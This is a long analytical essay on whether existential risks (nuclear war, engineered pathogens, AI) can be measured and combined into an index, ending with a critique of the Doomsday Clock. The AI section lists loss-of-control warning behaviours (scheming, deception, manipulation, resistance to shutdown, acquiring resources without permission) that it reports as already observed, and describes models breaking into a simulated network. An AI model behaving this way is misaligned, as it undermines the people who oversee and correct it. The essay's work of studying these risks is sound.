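For nuclear war, analysts can estimate how many warheads each country has and how many are ready to launch, and they can track which treaties are in force and how often nuclear powers confront each other. The number of warheads mainly affects how destructive a war would be, while their readiness affects how easily a false alarm could start one.

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required them to exchange data about their forces, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Nine days before the treaty expired, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) urged both countries to keep to the treaty's central limits and exchange data as a sign of good faith. For an index, the lapse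 removes both a restraint on the arsenals and a source of reliable figures about them.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also points to an 88-hour conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, and an almost complete lack of communication between nuclear adversaries about strategic stability. All three are plausible evidence of danger, but none has an assigned weight.

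Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war from history. He wrote in 2008 that he had searched for studies estimating how often nuclear deterrence would fail and had found none. For his own estimate, he used a method that engineers also apply to reactors: dividing a disaster into steps and multiplying the probability of each step, given the ones before it. He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and explained the calculation in a Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

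The first step is an event that could cause such a crisis. Hellman counted three in 50 years, or 6 percent a year: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for American missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, so he gave the second step a probability of one third. That makes the chance of a Cuban crisis 2 percent a year. He gave the third step, that someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis, a probability of 10 to 50 percent, which makes the yearly chance 0.2 to 1 percent. If those rates held for a century, the chance of at least one such use would be 18 to 63 percent.

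The fourth step is escalation to full-scale war. If its probability is also assumed to be 10 to 50 percent, the chance of such a war is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. An index of extinction would need one more step, from full-scale war to the death of everyone, and there is no historical data for that step.

The product of Hellman's first two probabilities depends only on there having been one Cuban crisis in 50 years. If a historian found ten events, instead of three, that could have caused a crisis, the first probability would rise to 20 percent a year and the second would fall to one in ten, but their product would still be 2 percent. A standard statistical method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 11 percent a year for the underlying rate, and even that range assumes the rate has stayed the same since 1960.

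The third step relies on opinion. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 crisis at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy thought they were about 1 percent. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure, partly because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. That is a good reason to doubt Bundy's estimate, but it does not establish the right one. With Bundy's 1 percent, the yearly chance of nuclear use drops to 0.02 percent, a fiftieth of Hellman's upper figure. Beard and colleagues complain that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

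Hellman called his result a lower bound, since a war could also start over Taiwan or Ukraine, or because of a faulty radar. It is a lower bound only if his probabilities for Cuba are not too high.

None of the steps includes the number of warheads. If both countries halved their arsenals, Hellman's figure would stay the same unless someone judged that smaller arsenals made a crisis or escalation less likely. Alert status fits into the chain more easily, because forces on high alert leave less time to correct a mistake. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use periods of heightened alert as a sign of crisis. They had little history to draw on. The main case of American strategic forces going to a significantly higher alert was the same 1962 crisis.

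To turn the chain into an index, someone would have to revise its inputs every year. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1 percent a year to 17 percent. Events can hardly test these estimates, because even at 17 percent a year, the chance of getting through four years of war without disaster is 48 percent.

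Hellman's call for a serious study had more effect than his numbers. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, the call led Congress to order a review of the methods for analysing nuclear risk.

### Engineered pathogens

The model for a laboratory accident has only two steps, infection and escape. Beard and colleagues describe enormous disagreement about experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals.

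The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby made the higher estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They took the infection rate from the records of American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four infections in some 2,000 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infection would spread widely at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives a yearly chance of 0.01 to 0.12 percent that a given laboratory starts a pandemic.

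Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose Rotterdam laboratory carried out such experiments, argued in reply in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that averages from other laboratories did not describe his own, which took many extra precautions. His calculation implied less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The upper figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is about 40 million times higher.

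The gap comes from different judgements about which laboratories are comparable and how much credit each precaution deserves. Fouchier was right that an average can mislead, since a well-run laboratory should be safer than a typical one. But multiplying the credit for each precaution can overstate how safe a laboratory is. Seven precautions that each stop nine out of ten accidents would together cut the risk by a factor of ten million if they failed independently. But if exhaustion or bad management leads the staff to neglect all seven on one day in a thousand, the precautions can cut the risk by no more than a factor of about a thousand, however well they work on other days.

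An estimate as low as Fouchier's also has to allow for the chance that it is mistaken. If there is one chance in a million that his reasoning is wrong and the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is correct, that alone adds a risk of one in ten billion a year, more than three times his whole estimate. A list of precautions therefore cannot support a claim of one in 33 billion, although this does not show that the higher figures are right.

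For a yearly index, the model would need yearly figures for the number of laboratories doing dangerous work, the hours their staff spend on it, and the infections among those staff. Laboratories have reasons to keep quiet about accidents, so if a government made reporting compulsory, recorded infections might jump even in a year when the work had become safer.

For deliberate attacks, Beard and colleagues describe a method that extrapolates from small events to large ones, assuming that the number of deaths follows a regular pattern called a power law. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose an attack that kills at least a thousand people happens once in ten years. One that kills at least a billion would happen once in 10,000 years if attacks a hundred times deadlier are ten times rarer, but once in ten million years if they are a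 hundred times rarer. A handful of small attacks is too little data to determine which rate is right, and a new technology could change the rate.

Neither method estimates the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a pathogen would have to infect submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples to kill everyone. An index could record how many people live in such isolation and how long they could support themselves. Those figures would probably be more reliable than any estimate of how many terrorists want to end the world.

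### Artificial intelligence

Researchers measure the abilities of AI systems often and in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

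The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start.

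These are good indicators by several of the usual tests, because their methods are explicit, other people can repeat them, and the readings respond quickly to real changes. But they measure only what an AI model can do when asked. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a risk model would also have to include what AI models do unasked, what their users want, how well the safeguards work when they are switched on, and what defenders do. Because of defenders, a higher score might mean more danger or less, since a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that needs to repair them.

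Researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. If the time horizon rose from 27 hours to 270, someone who thinks an AI would need to carry out secret plans lasting years before it could seize power might barely change their estimate. The estimate might double for someone who expects disaster to begin when AI takes over AI research and quickly builds far stronger systems. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier at least agreed on which quantities to multiply, whereas these two people would need different formulas that use the time horizon in different places.

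Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out step-by-step pathways for six kinds of AI catastrophe, from misuse in making weapons to a gradual loss of human control. Chin attaches no probabilities to them, and observes that AI risk management puts less emphasis on quantitative models than risk management in other fields. In the weapons pathway, a model can help make a biological or chemical weapon, someone releases the weapon, and many people die. Researchers could in principle estimate the probability of each step. Other pathways involve feedback, where many small failures interact, as when a minor disruption brings down a tightly connected supply chain. These are hard to model as a simple chain of probabilities because each step changes the likelihood of the others.

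Lacking a model, some researchers have proposed watching for warning signs. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone call these signs "canaries", after the birds miners used to detect bad air. They propose that experts draw a diagram of the milestones on the way to a major development in AI, with arrows showing which milestones depend on which. A milestone that many others depend on makes a good canary. The method helps people decide what to monitor and requires experts to spell out their assumptions. But the diagram is only as good as the experts' understanding, and AI may develop in a way it doesn't include.

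The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of its operators
- deception
- resistance to being shut down or corrected
- acquiring resources without permission
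- pursuing the wrong goal competently in new situations
- gradual drift away from the behaviour its developers intended

The institute then defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviours only in experiments. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people have lost effective control and cannot correct the system. The institute finds that all seven behaviours have appeared in some form, in experiments, academic research or deployed systems.

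These levels resemble the Torino scale but are not based on probabilities. Torino level 3 requires a collision chance of at least 1 percent, whereas nobody has estimated how much more likely a catastrophe is at warning level 3 than at level 2. Two careful analysts could also assign different levels to the same evidence. One criterion for level 4 is that a single case shows three or more of the behaviours, and another is that incidents are widespread, so they could disagree if one laboratory reported a single such case. The number of incidents would also grow as more people used AI or as researchers looked harder, even if each system were as safe as before.

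Murray, Papadatos and colleagues took a step towards a real risk model in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They started from the premise that a model's capabilities indicate risk but do not measure it. In a pilot study, they gave experts information from Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, and asked for probabilities. If experts could estimate in advance how likely a harm would be at each score, a new test result would change the risk estimate by a fixed rule, as an index requires. The estimates would still be judgements, and a test stops being informative once models pass all of it. The UK institute's hardest network has nearly reached that point, since a model that breaks in on every run can improve only by doing it faster or for less money.

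## Combining separate dangers into one figure

Even if every danger could be measured, the makers of an index would have to combine the measurements into one figure. Statisticians have a standard procedure for this, which they use mainly to compare countries. It suits existential risk badly because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. Good hospitals may make up for a country's poor schools, but protection against asteroids is no use if a pandemic has already caused human extinction.

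### How statisticians build a composite index

The usual guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Four of its ten steps affect the result most: choosing, rescaling, weighting and combining the indicators.

Choosing indicators requires a clear definition, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Index makers are supposed to start from what they want to measure, not from the data they happen to have. They should also avoid mixing effort with results, as an innovation index does if it adds research spending to the number of new products. A biosafety score that included spending on laboratories would have the same fault, since the score would rise with spending even if the spending prevented nothing.

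Indicators come in different units, so the makers rescale them to a common range. One popular method is

score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If nuclear warhead counts between 12,000 and 70,000 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a count of 41,000 scores 0.5. One extreme value can stretch the range and squeeze all the other scores together. Rescaling also discards the size of each danger. Warheads and laboratory infections could both score 0.5 even if one of them added a thousand times more to the probability of extinction, and the weights would then have to account for that difference.

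The OECD concedes that, whatever method an index's makers use, "weights are essentially value judgements". Even giving every indicator the same weight, as many makers do, is not neutral. If an index has five indicators for nuclear war and one for engineered pathogens, equal weights make nuclear war count five times as much. Other makers ask experts to divide a budget of points among the indicators. The experts may then give an indicator such as ozone pollution more points because they think governments have done too little about it, rather than because it is more important.

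The choice of weights can change the results. On a United Nations index of technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth of 23 countries when all eight indicators counted equally, but second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs.

The weights in an index of existential risk would be claims of fact as well as value. For example, they would imply an answer to whether cutting nuclear arsenals by a tenth lowers the probability of extinction more than closing a dangerous laboratory does. Nobody knows the correct answer, and it doesn't depend on how experts vote.

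### When a good score can offset a bad one

Most index makers add up the weighted scores. A good score on one indicator can then make up for a bad score on another, which statisticians call compensation. The OECD gives the example of two countries scored on four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their living conditions would be very different.

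When an index adds scores together, high scores in some areas can hide a serious weakness in another. Saisana's *An inventory of Risk-related or Resilience-related Composite Indicators and Ratings* (2012) lists 44 ratings, including the International Country Risk Guide, which gives a country up to 100 points for political risk and up to 50 each for financial and economic risk, then halves the total. A country that lost 40 of its political points and none of the others would score 80, which is enough for the "very low risk" category.

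Index makers can limit compensation by using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. In the OECD's example, this lowers the uneven country's score to 2.14 and leaves the even one's at 6. It also gives countries more reason to improve their low scores. Raising one of the uneven country's 1s to 2 increases its overall score by 19 percent, while adding a point to any of the even country's indicators increases its overall score by only 4 percent.

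Some rules allow no compensation. An analyst can compare countries in pairs and count the indicators on which each does better, so that a huge lead counts no more than a slight one. A simpler rule is to take the worst score as the overall score.

The worst-score rule ignores every danger except the largest, though it might seem right for existential risk because one danger is enough to end humanity. Suppose one danger has a 6 percent chance of causing extinction and ten others have a 5 percent chance each. The rule gives 6 percent, but if the dangers are independent, the total chance of extinction is about 44 percent.

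### One catastrophe is enough

Humanity survives only if it escapes every danger, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of escaping each one. If the dangers are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ over the same period, the total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table uses invented numbers for two dangers to compare this total with an ordinary average. The average gives equal weight to the proportional change in each danger's probability.

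| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | 10% | 11% | +10% |
| Existential risk from nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.05% | −50% |
| Equally weighted index | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Total probability | 10.09% | 11.04% | +9.5% |

The index falls by a fifth while the world becomes more dangerous, because it gives halving a tiny danger the same weight as halving a large one. Nuclear risk falls by 0.05 percentage points, while AI risk rises by 1 percentage point, twenty times as much.

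A consumer price index avoids this mistake by weighting each price change by its share of spending. An index of existential risk could similarly weight each danger by its share of the total risk, about 99 percent for AI and 1 percent for nuclear war. The weighted changes then add up to a rise of 9.4 percent, very close to the true figure. But anyone who knew these shares would already have the probabilities and could put them straight into the formula.

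The geometric mean solves the problem only when applied to the chances of surviving each danger, because their product is humanity's overall chance of survival. Applied to the two probabilities of catastrophe, it falls by 26 percent, which is a worse result than the simple average gives.

In the total probability, a fall of one percentage point in one danger roughly cancels a rise of one point in another. This rate of exchange follows from the probabilities themselves, whereas the makers of a composite index choose the rate.

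The formula also requires each p to be the chance that a danger would end humanity if nothing else did so first. An expert might instead estimate the chance that AI will actually cause extinction. Only one danger can be the actual cause, so estimates of this second kind should be added together. For two dangers at 30 percent each, the formula gives 51 percent and the sum gives 60 percent. An index that mixed the two kinds of estimate would have no clear meaning.

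### What the formula leaves unsolved

The formula assumes the dangers are independent, but they are not. Willis and colleagues name interactions between dangers as one of four factors that determine how the overall risk changes. The first consequence they list for AI is that it amplifies existing dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Sometimes a shared cause, such as rivalry between great powers, makes two catastrophes likely in the same circumstances. The chance of at least one is then lower than the formula for independent dangers gives, because many of the futures that contain one catastrophe also contain the other. The error is limited, since two dangers of 10 percent each come to 19 percent if they are independent and between 10 and 20 percent however they are related.

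A worse error can arise when one disaster makes another more deadly and experts have assessed each on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1 percent chance of directly causing extinction. An engineered pandemic has a 0.2 percent chance of causing extinction in peacetime, but a 4 percent chance after a war has wrecked hospitals and governments. Adding the direct risk from war to the peacetime risk from the pandemic gives 0.25 percent. The true total is 0.44 percent, about three quarters higher. The OECD gives a similar warning about adding up environmental scores, citing laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

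The same scenario can also appear under two headings. If terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen, one expert might count the result as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from pathogens, and both figures include the same 1 percent for this scenario. Adding them gives 13 percent, but the correct total is 12. The index's makers can prevent this by assigning every scenario to exactly one heading, though the choice affects how dangerous each field of research appears.

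Composite indices have a related problem when indicators rise and fall together. Two AI benchmarks may reflect the same general ability, so an index that includes both gives that ability double weight. Correlation alone doesn't show whether this has happened. The OECD discusses an index of business readiness in which the share of firms using the internet had a correlation of 0.88 with the share that had a website. The OECD leaves open whether the two indicators measure the same thing, because the answer depends on what the index is meant to capture.

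No list of dangers is complete. In 1930, nobody would have known to include nuclear weapons. Willis and colleagues studied six dangers because Congress had named six, and they warn that others could emerge at any time. *This is How the World Ends* (Common Dreams, 2015) lists twelve, including nanotechnology, bad global governance and an entry for "uncertain risks". An index could also hold a reserve for unknown dangers, but there is no data to determine its size. Without a reserve, the index would jump whenever scientists identified a new danger, even one that had always existed. Adding a reserve would require the index's makers to decide how much of each newly identified danger it had already covered.

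Uncertainty about one large danger can also outweigh everything known about the others. Suppose that natural dangers together have a 0.01 percent chance of ending humanity this century, nuclear war has a 0.1 percent chance, and the estimate for AI runs from 1 to 20 percent. The total then runs from about 1.1 to 20.1 percent. If astronomers and volcanologists ruled out every natural danger, the range would still round to the same figures. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the risk from AI and little rigorous modelling of it. If that risk is anywhere near as large as some experts think, the combined index would mostly reflect opinion about AI.

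### What a statistical audit can test

Makers of composite indices check how much their choices affect the results. INFORM Risk, which the European Commission produces with the United Nations and other humanitarian organisations, scores 191 countries from 0 to 10 on their risk of a humanitarian crisis. It combines 74 indicators under three headings: hazards and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) examined the 2024 edition.

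They recalculated the index 5,000 times. Each run used random weights within 25 percent of the official ones, and also varied the method for filling in missing data and a constant that the makers add to avoid zeros in the geometric mean. In the typical run, only 17 countries fell into a different risk class from their official one, and each moved by a single class. For each country except nine, the middle 90 percent of its scores spanned no more than one point.

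This is strong evidence that modest changes to those choices would make little difference. But Lagüera González and Smallenbroek did not vary the underlying theory, the selection of indicators, the rescaling method or the use of the geometric mean, and they assumed that the data contained no errors. They also did not compare the scores with the crises countries later suffered, as researchers could with the Global Health Security Index once a pandemic had arrived. They work for the Joint Research Centre, which developed INFORM Risk.

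An index of existential risk could pass this kind of test and still move in the wrong direction. In the example of AI and nuclear war, each danger starts with a weight of 50 percent. Varying the weights by a quarter puts AI's weight anywhere from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The index falls in every run, by between 12.5 and 27.5 percent, so an auditor would call the fall robust. The index would rise only if AI's weight were more than 83 percent.

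The auditors' check on correlations would cause a different problem. They look for correlations of about 0.30 to 0.95 between indicators under the same heading, on the theory that these all reflect one phenomenon. INFORM's natural hazards mostly fail this check because different disasters strike different places; landlocked countries, for instance, have no coastal floods. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that earthquakes, cyclones and coastal floods therefore have a negligible relationship with the final score. Japan scores above 9 on four of the seven natural hazards but only 2.3 on the whole index, which puts it in the "low" class. Some of that drop is sensible, since a rich country copes better with disasters. The auditors nevertheless suggest that the makers try counting only each country's three worst hazards, so that low scores on the others don't dilute them.

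Existential risks are often unrelated to each other. An asteroid impact does not become more likely because AI has become more dangerous. An index limited to indicators that move together would therefore have to leave out real ways humanity could die out.

### Publishing the dangers separately

The OECD quotes a description of two camps of statisticians, "aggregators" and "non-aggregators", who disagree about whether to combine indicators into a single figure. Aggregators think that such a figure can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of journalists and politicians. Non-aggregators would publish a good set of indicators, often called a dashboard, without combining them, because they regard any weighting as arbitrary.

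The planetary boundaries framework, which dates from 2009, takes the second approach. It sets a safe limit for each of nine processes that keep the Earth stable and able to support life, such as the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research assesses all nine every year, most recently in *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026). Seven are now beyond their limits and at the highest levels on record, while ozone depletion and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, according to *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026). *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) puts four of the seven, including climate change, in a high-risk zone and the other three at increasing risk.

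Boris Sakschewski, one of the lead scientists, compared the planet to a patient with high cholesterol, poor liver values and bad lung function. "Each one is dangerous on its own, but they can amplify each other," he said in The Daily Star's *How healthy is our planet?*. The comparison suggests why someone might prefer separate readings, since a doctor who averaged a patient's cholesterol with their lung function would learn less than one who looked at both.

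People still turn the nine readings into one number. The institute's own website, *Planetary Health Check* (2026), leads with the count of boundaries crossed, seven out of nine. That count is a crude composite index that gives every boundary equal weight and counts only whether it has been crossed. DW's *State of climate change* (2025) had reported the same count a year earlier, so the index had not changed, although Sakschewski said in 2026 that pressure was rising on every boundary already crossed. Even a single reading can combine different conditions, since the global figure for airborne particles can mask unsafe levels in some regions.

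Willis and colleagues went further and gave some dangers no number. Instead, they asked the same questions about each danger: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They did not want to rely on deaths alone, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop society from functioning. The table summarises their findings on likelihood and evidence.

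| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One impact in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear when, where and with what global effects |
| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
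| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

These likelihoods can't go directly into the formula, because they describe different events over different periods and none is a probability of extinction. For example, humanity survived the most recent supereruption, 26,000 years ago. To combine the rows, someone would have to estimate how likely each event is to cause extinction, which is the step with the least evidence.

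Willis and colleagues argue that describing how each danger unfolds shows which parts of the process researchers understand and which they don't, and helps officials find places to intervene. Officials can find these places without knowing how likely the danger is. In one example, a government worried about a severe solar storm could shield its electrical equipment, stockpile transformers, which take a long time to make, or store food for the blackout.

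But the official needs some idea of probability to decide whether the transformers are a better purchase than a vaccine programme. A government that buys one and not the other has made a trade-off, even if nobody has written down the weights. An index that keeps the dangers separate leaves those weights implicit in the budget, where citizens may find them harder to examine. Some purchases avoid this difficulty because they help against several dangers at once, as stored food would after any disaster that darkened the sky. But most budgets still contain choices that depend on the size of each danger.

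Such choices do not require a total, however, because they depend on how much each programme would reduce the risk. Suppose one programme would cut AI risk from 10 to 9.9 percent, and another, at the same cost, would cut nuclear risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The first would lower the total by about 0.1 of a percentage point and the second by about 0.045, so the first would achieve roughly twice as much for the same money. An official could reach much the same answer by comparing the two reductions directly.

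*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) bases the value of research on the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk. The method compares the result an official could expect by choosing now with the result they could expect if they first learned the true size of the risks and the true effect of each option. If the official would choose the same programme either way, better estimates have no value for that decision, however uncertain the danger is.

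The case for a single total is stronger for tracking progress than for setting budgets, because a dashboard of separate figures can't show whether overall risk is going up or down when some dangers are rising and others falling.

The makers could publish both the parts and the total. The OECD recommends that users be able to break an index down into the values behind it. For existential risk, the makers would show the probability of each danger, its range and the rule for combining them, so that readers could replace any figure they disputed. In the example of AI and nuclear war, the total rose from 10.09 to 11.04 percent. A reader who thought that AI risk had stayed at 1 percent throughout could change that figure and would see the total fall from 1.10 to 1.05 percent.

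## What existing clocks, scales and country indices measure

Several publications combine many dangers into a single reading, and a newspaper reader could easily mistake one for an index of existential risk. Their names are a poor guide to what they measure, so judging their construct validity means finding out who produces each reading, from what material and by what rule.

### The Doomsday Clock

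The best-known candidate, the Doomsday Clock, began as a cover design for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project had founded in 1945. It first appeared in 1947 with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for nuclear catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that position because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

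An index can have an arbitrary starting point. Statisticians start a price index at 100 for convenience, but the rule for moving it afterwards matters. The Clock has always moved according to somebody's judgement. Until 1973 the magazine's editor decided when to move the hands, according to Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018). The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now decides. Its members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, and they consult a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates.

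CNN (2018) reported that the Science and Security Board meets in June and November and answers two questions. One is whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than it was a year earlier, and the other makes the same comparison with all the years since the Clock began. If the answers call for a move, the board makes it in January. The table shows some of the settings, with reasons taken from the Bulletin's history and History Hit's *What is the Doomsday Clock?*

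| Year | Time to midnight | Reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | It looked right on the cover |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation, and their scientists cooperate |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the end of the Cold War |
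| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and the collapse of international agreements |

Because the board compares years, the hands of the Doomsday Clock might at least rank them by danger, but they don't show how much the danger differs from one year to another. In 1963 the editor moved the hands back five minutes. In 2025 the board moved them forward one second and told readers to take even that as "an indication of extreme danger". If every second represented the same amount of danger, the events behind the 1963 move would have reduced the danger by 300 times as much as the events of 2024 increased it. More likely, the moves have had to shrink because there is little room left before midnight.

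The Clock also has little room at the end far from midnight. Langsdorf drew only the last quarter of an hour, so the 1991 setting was outside the dial's range, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, compares the Clock to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. A narrow range alone is a weak objection, since a fever thermometer also covers only a few degrees. Unlike a thermometer's degrees, though, the Clock's minutes are not all the same size.

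Critics of the Doomsday Clock often cite the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight when the crisis began in October 1962, did not move while it lasted, and went back to twelve the following year. Taken literally, this would mean that the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War was no worse than an ordinary week in 1961. Kennette Benedict of the Bulletin replied, in a Q&A reproduced by Middle East Transparent, that too little was known during the crisis about the circumstances or the likely outcome, and that afterwards the American and Soviet governments installed a direct telephone line and signed the test ban.

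Benedict's answer is reasonable for a figure that describes standing conditions. The hotline and the treaty may well have made 1964 safer than 1961, and an annual reading cannot follow a crisis that is over in days. The setting before the crisis is harder to defend. The editor had moved the hands back from two minutes to seven in 1960, on the grounds that the superpowers were avoiding direct confrontation, and less than three years later they came close to nuclear war. One crisis doesn't prove the 1960 setting was wrong, because unlikely things happen. But historians have since learned a good deal about how close the war came, including the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines. Statisticians would have revised the setting for 1962 in light of this evidence, but it is still seven minutes.

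The range of dangers behind the setting has also grown. Lifehacker Australia dates the change to 2007, when the board began considering climate change as well as nuclear weapons, though in 1980 the editors had already cited "crises of resources" and a trend toward irrationality in the conduct of states. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also discusses AI, the decline of American public health agencies, and "mirror life", meaning bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. It says the rise of nationalistic autocracy makes the other threats harder to reverse.

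Mirror bacteria belong on the Doomsday Clock's list of dangers if the scientists who warned about them are right. Adding new dangers, though, makes the Clock's settings harder to compare over time. The 1953 and 2018 settings were both two minutes to midnight, but they covered different dangers. To compare them, someone would have to work out what the 1953 setting would have been with climate change included, or the 2018 setting without it.

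The clock's setting also reflects how well the board thinks leaders are responding. In 2015 the board moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, citing failures of political leadership, while acknowledging "modestly positive developments" on climate change. In 2026 it again blamed a "failure of leadership". Bad leadership can raise the risk of catastrophe, but a government can also do less than the board hoped in a year when the danger falls, and nobody outside the board can tell which of the two a change in the setting reflects.

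The Bulletin itself published a careful statement of this objection, Vaidyanathan's (2022) *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*. A student debating team at Stanford spent hours in the magazine's archives trying to find out how the board sets the time. The students agreed that the board had considered the world situation carefully, but they could not find out how many seconds the Trump administration had added or the Biden administration had removed. Their captain, Sarah Yribarren, thought the board had judged the general mood and then "put a number for the vibe". She wanted a rubric for translating events into seconds. When Vaidyanathan asked where she would set the Clock, she guessed four minutes to midnight.

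Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, had already answered a similar attack by the psychologist Steven Pinker by pointing to the board's "painstaking and serious process". There is no reason to doubt that description, but a painstaking process can still be impossible for others to repeat. Readers could not work out from the 2026 statement why the board chose 85 seconds rather than 80 or 60.

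The Bulletin's other defence is that the Clock was never meant to predict anything. In 2015 a journalist asked why anyone should believe a warning that the magazine had been giving for 68 years, and panel members replied that they were "not in the business of forecasting". Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, accepted this and wrote in The Conversation that the Clock measures the "strong feeling of urgency" of the people who set it, rather than time, probability or distance.

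That seems right, and it fits what is known about how the board works. It also makes the Clock weak evidence about risk, but still some evidence, because well-informed people are more likely to be alarmed when there is cause for alarm. The board could easily strengthen that evidence by publishing how each member answered the two questions, so that readers would know whether a one-second move came from a unanimous board or a split one.

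Others still treat the Clock as a measurement. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, call it an "attempt to forecast", and the Bulletin itself calls it a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability in its statement. Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, list three signs of growing global risk: about 60 active conflicts, seven planetary boundaries crossed, and the Clock's setting at the time, 89 seconds. The board had already considered wars and climate change in choosing that setting, so the list partly double-counts them.

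### A survey of worries and three ratings of AI

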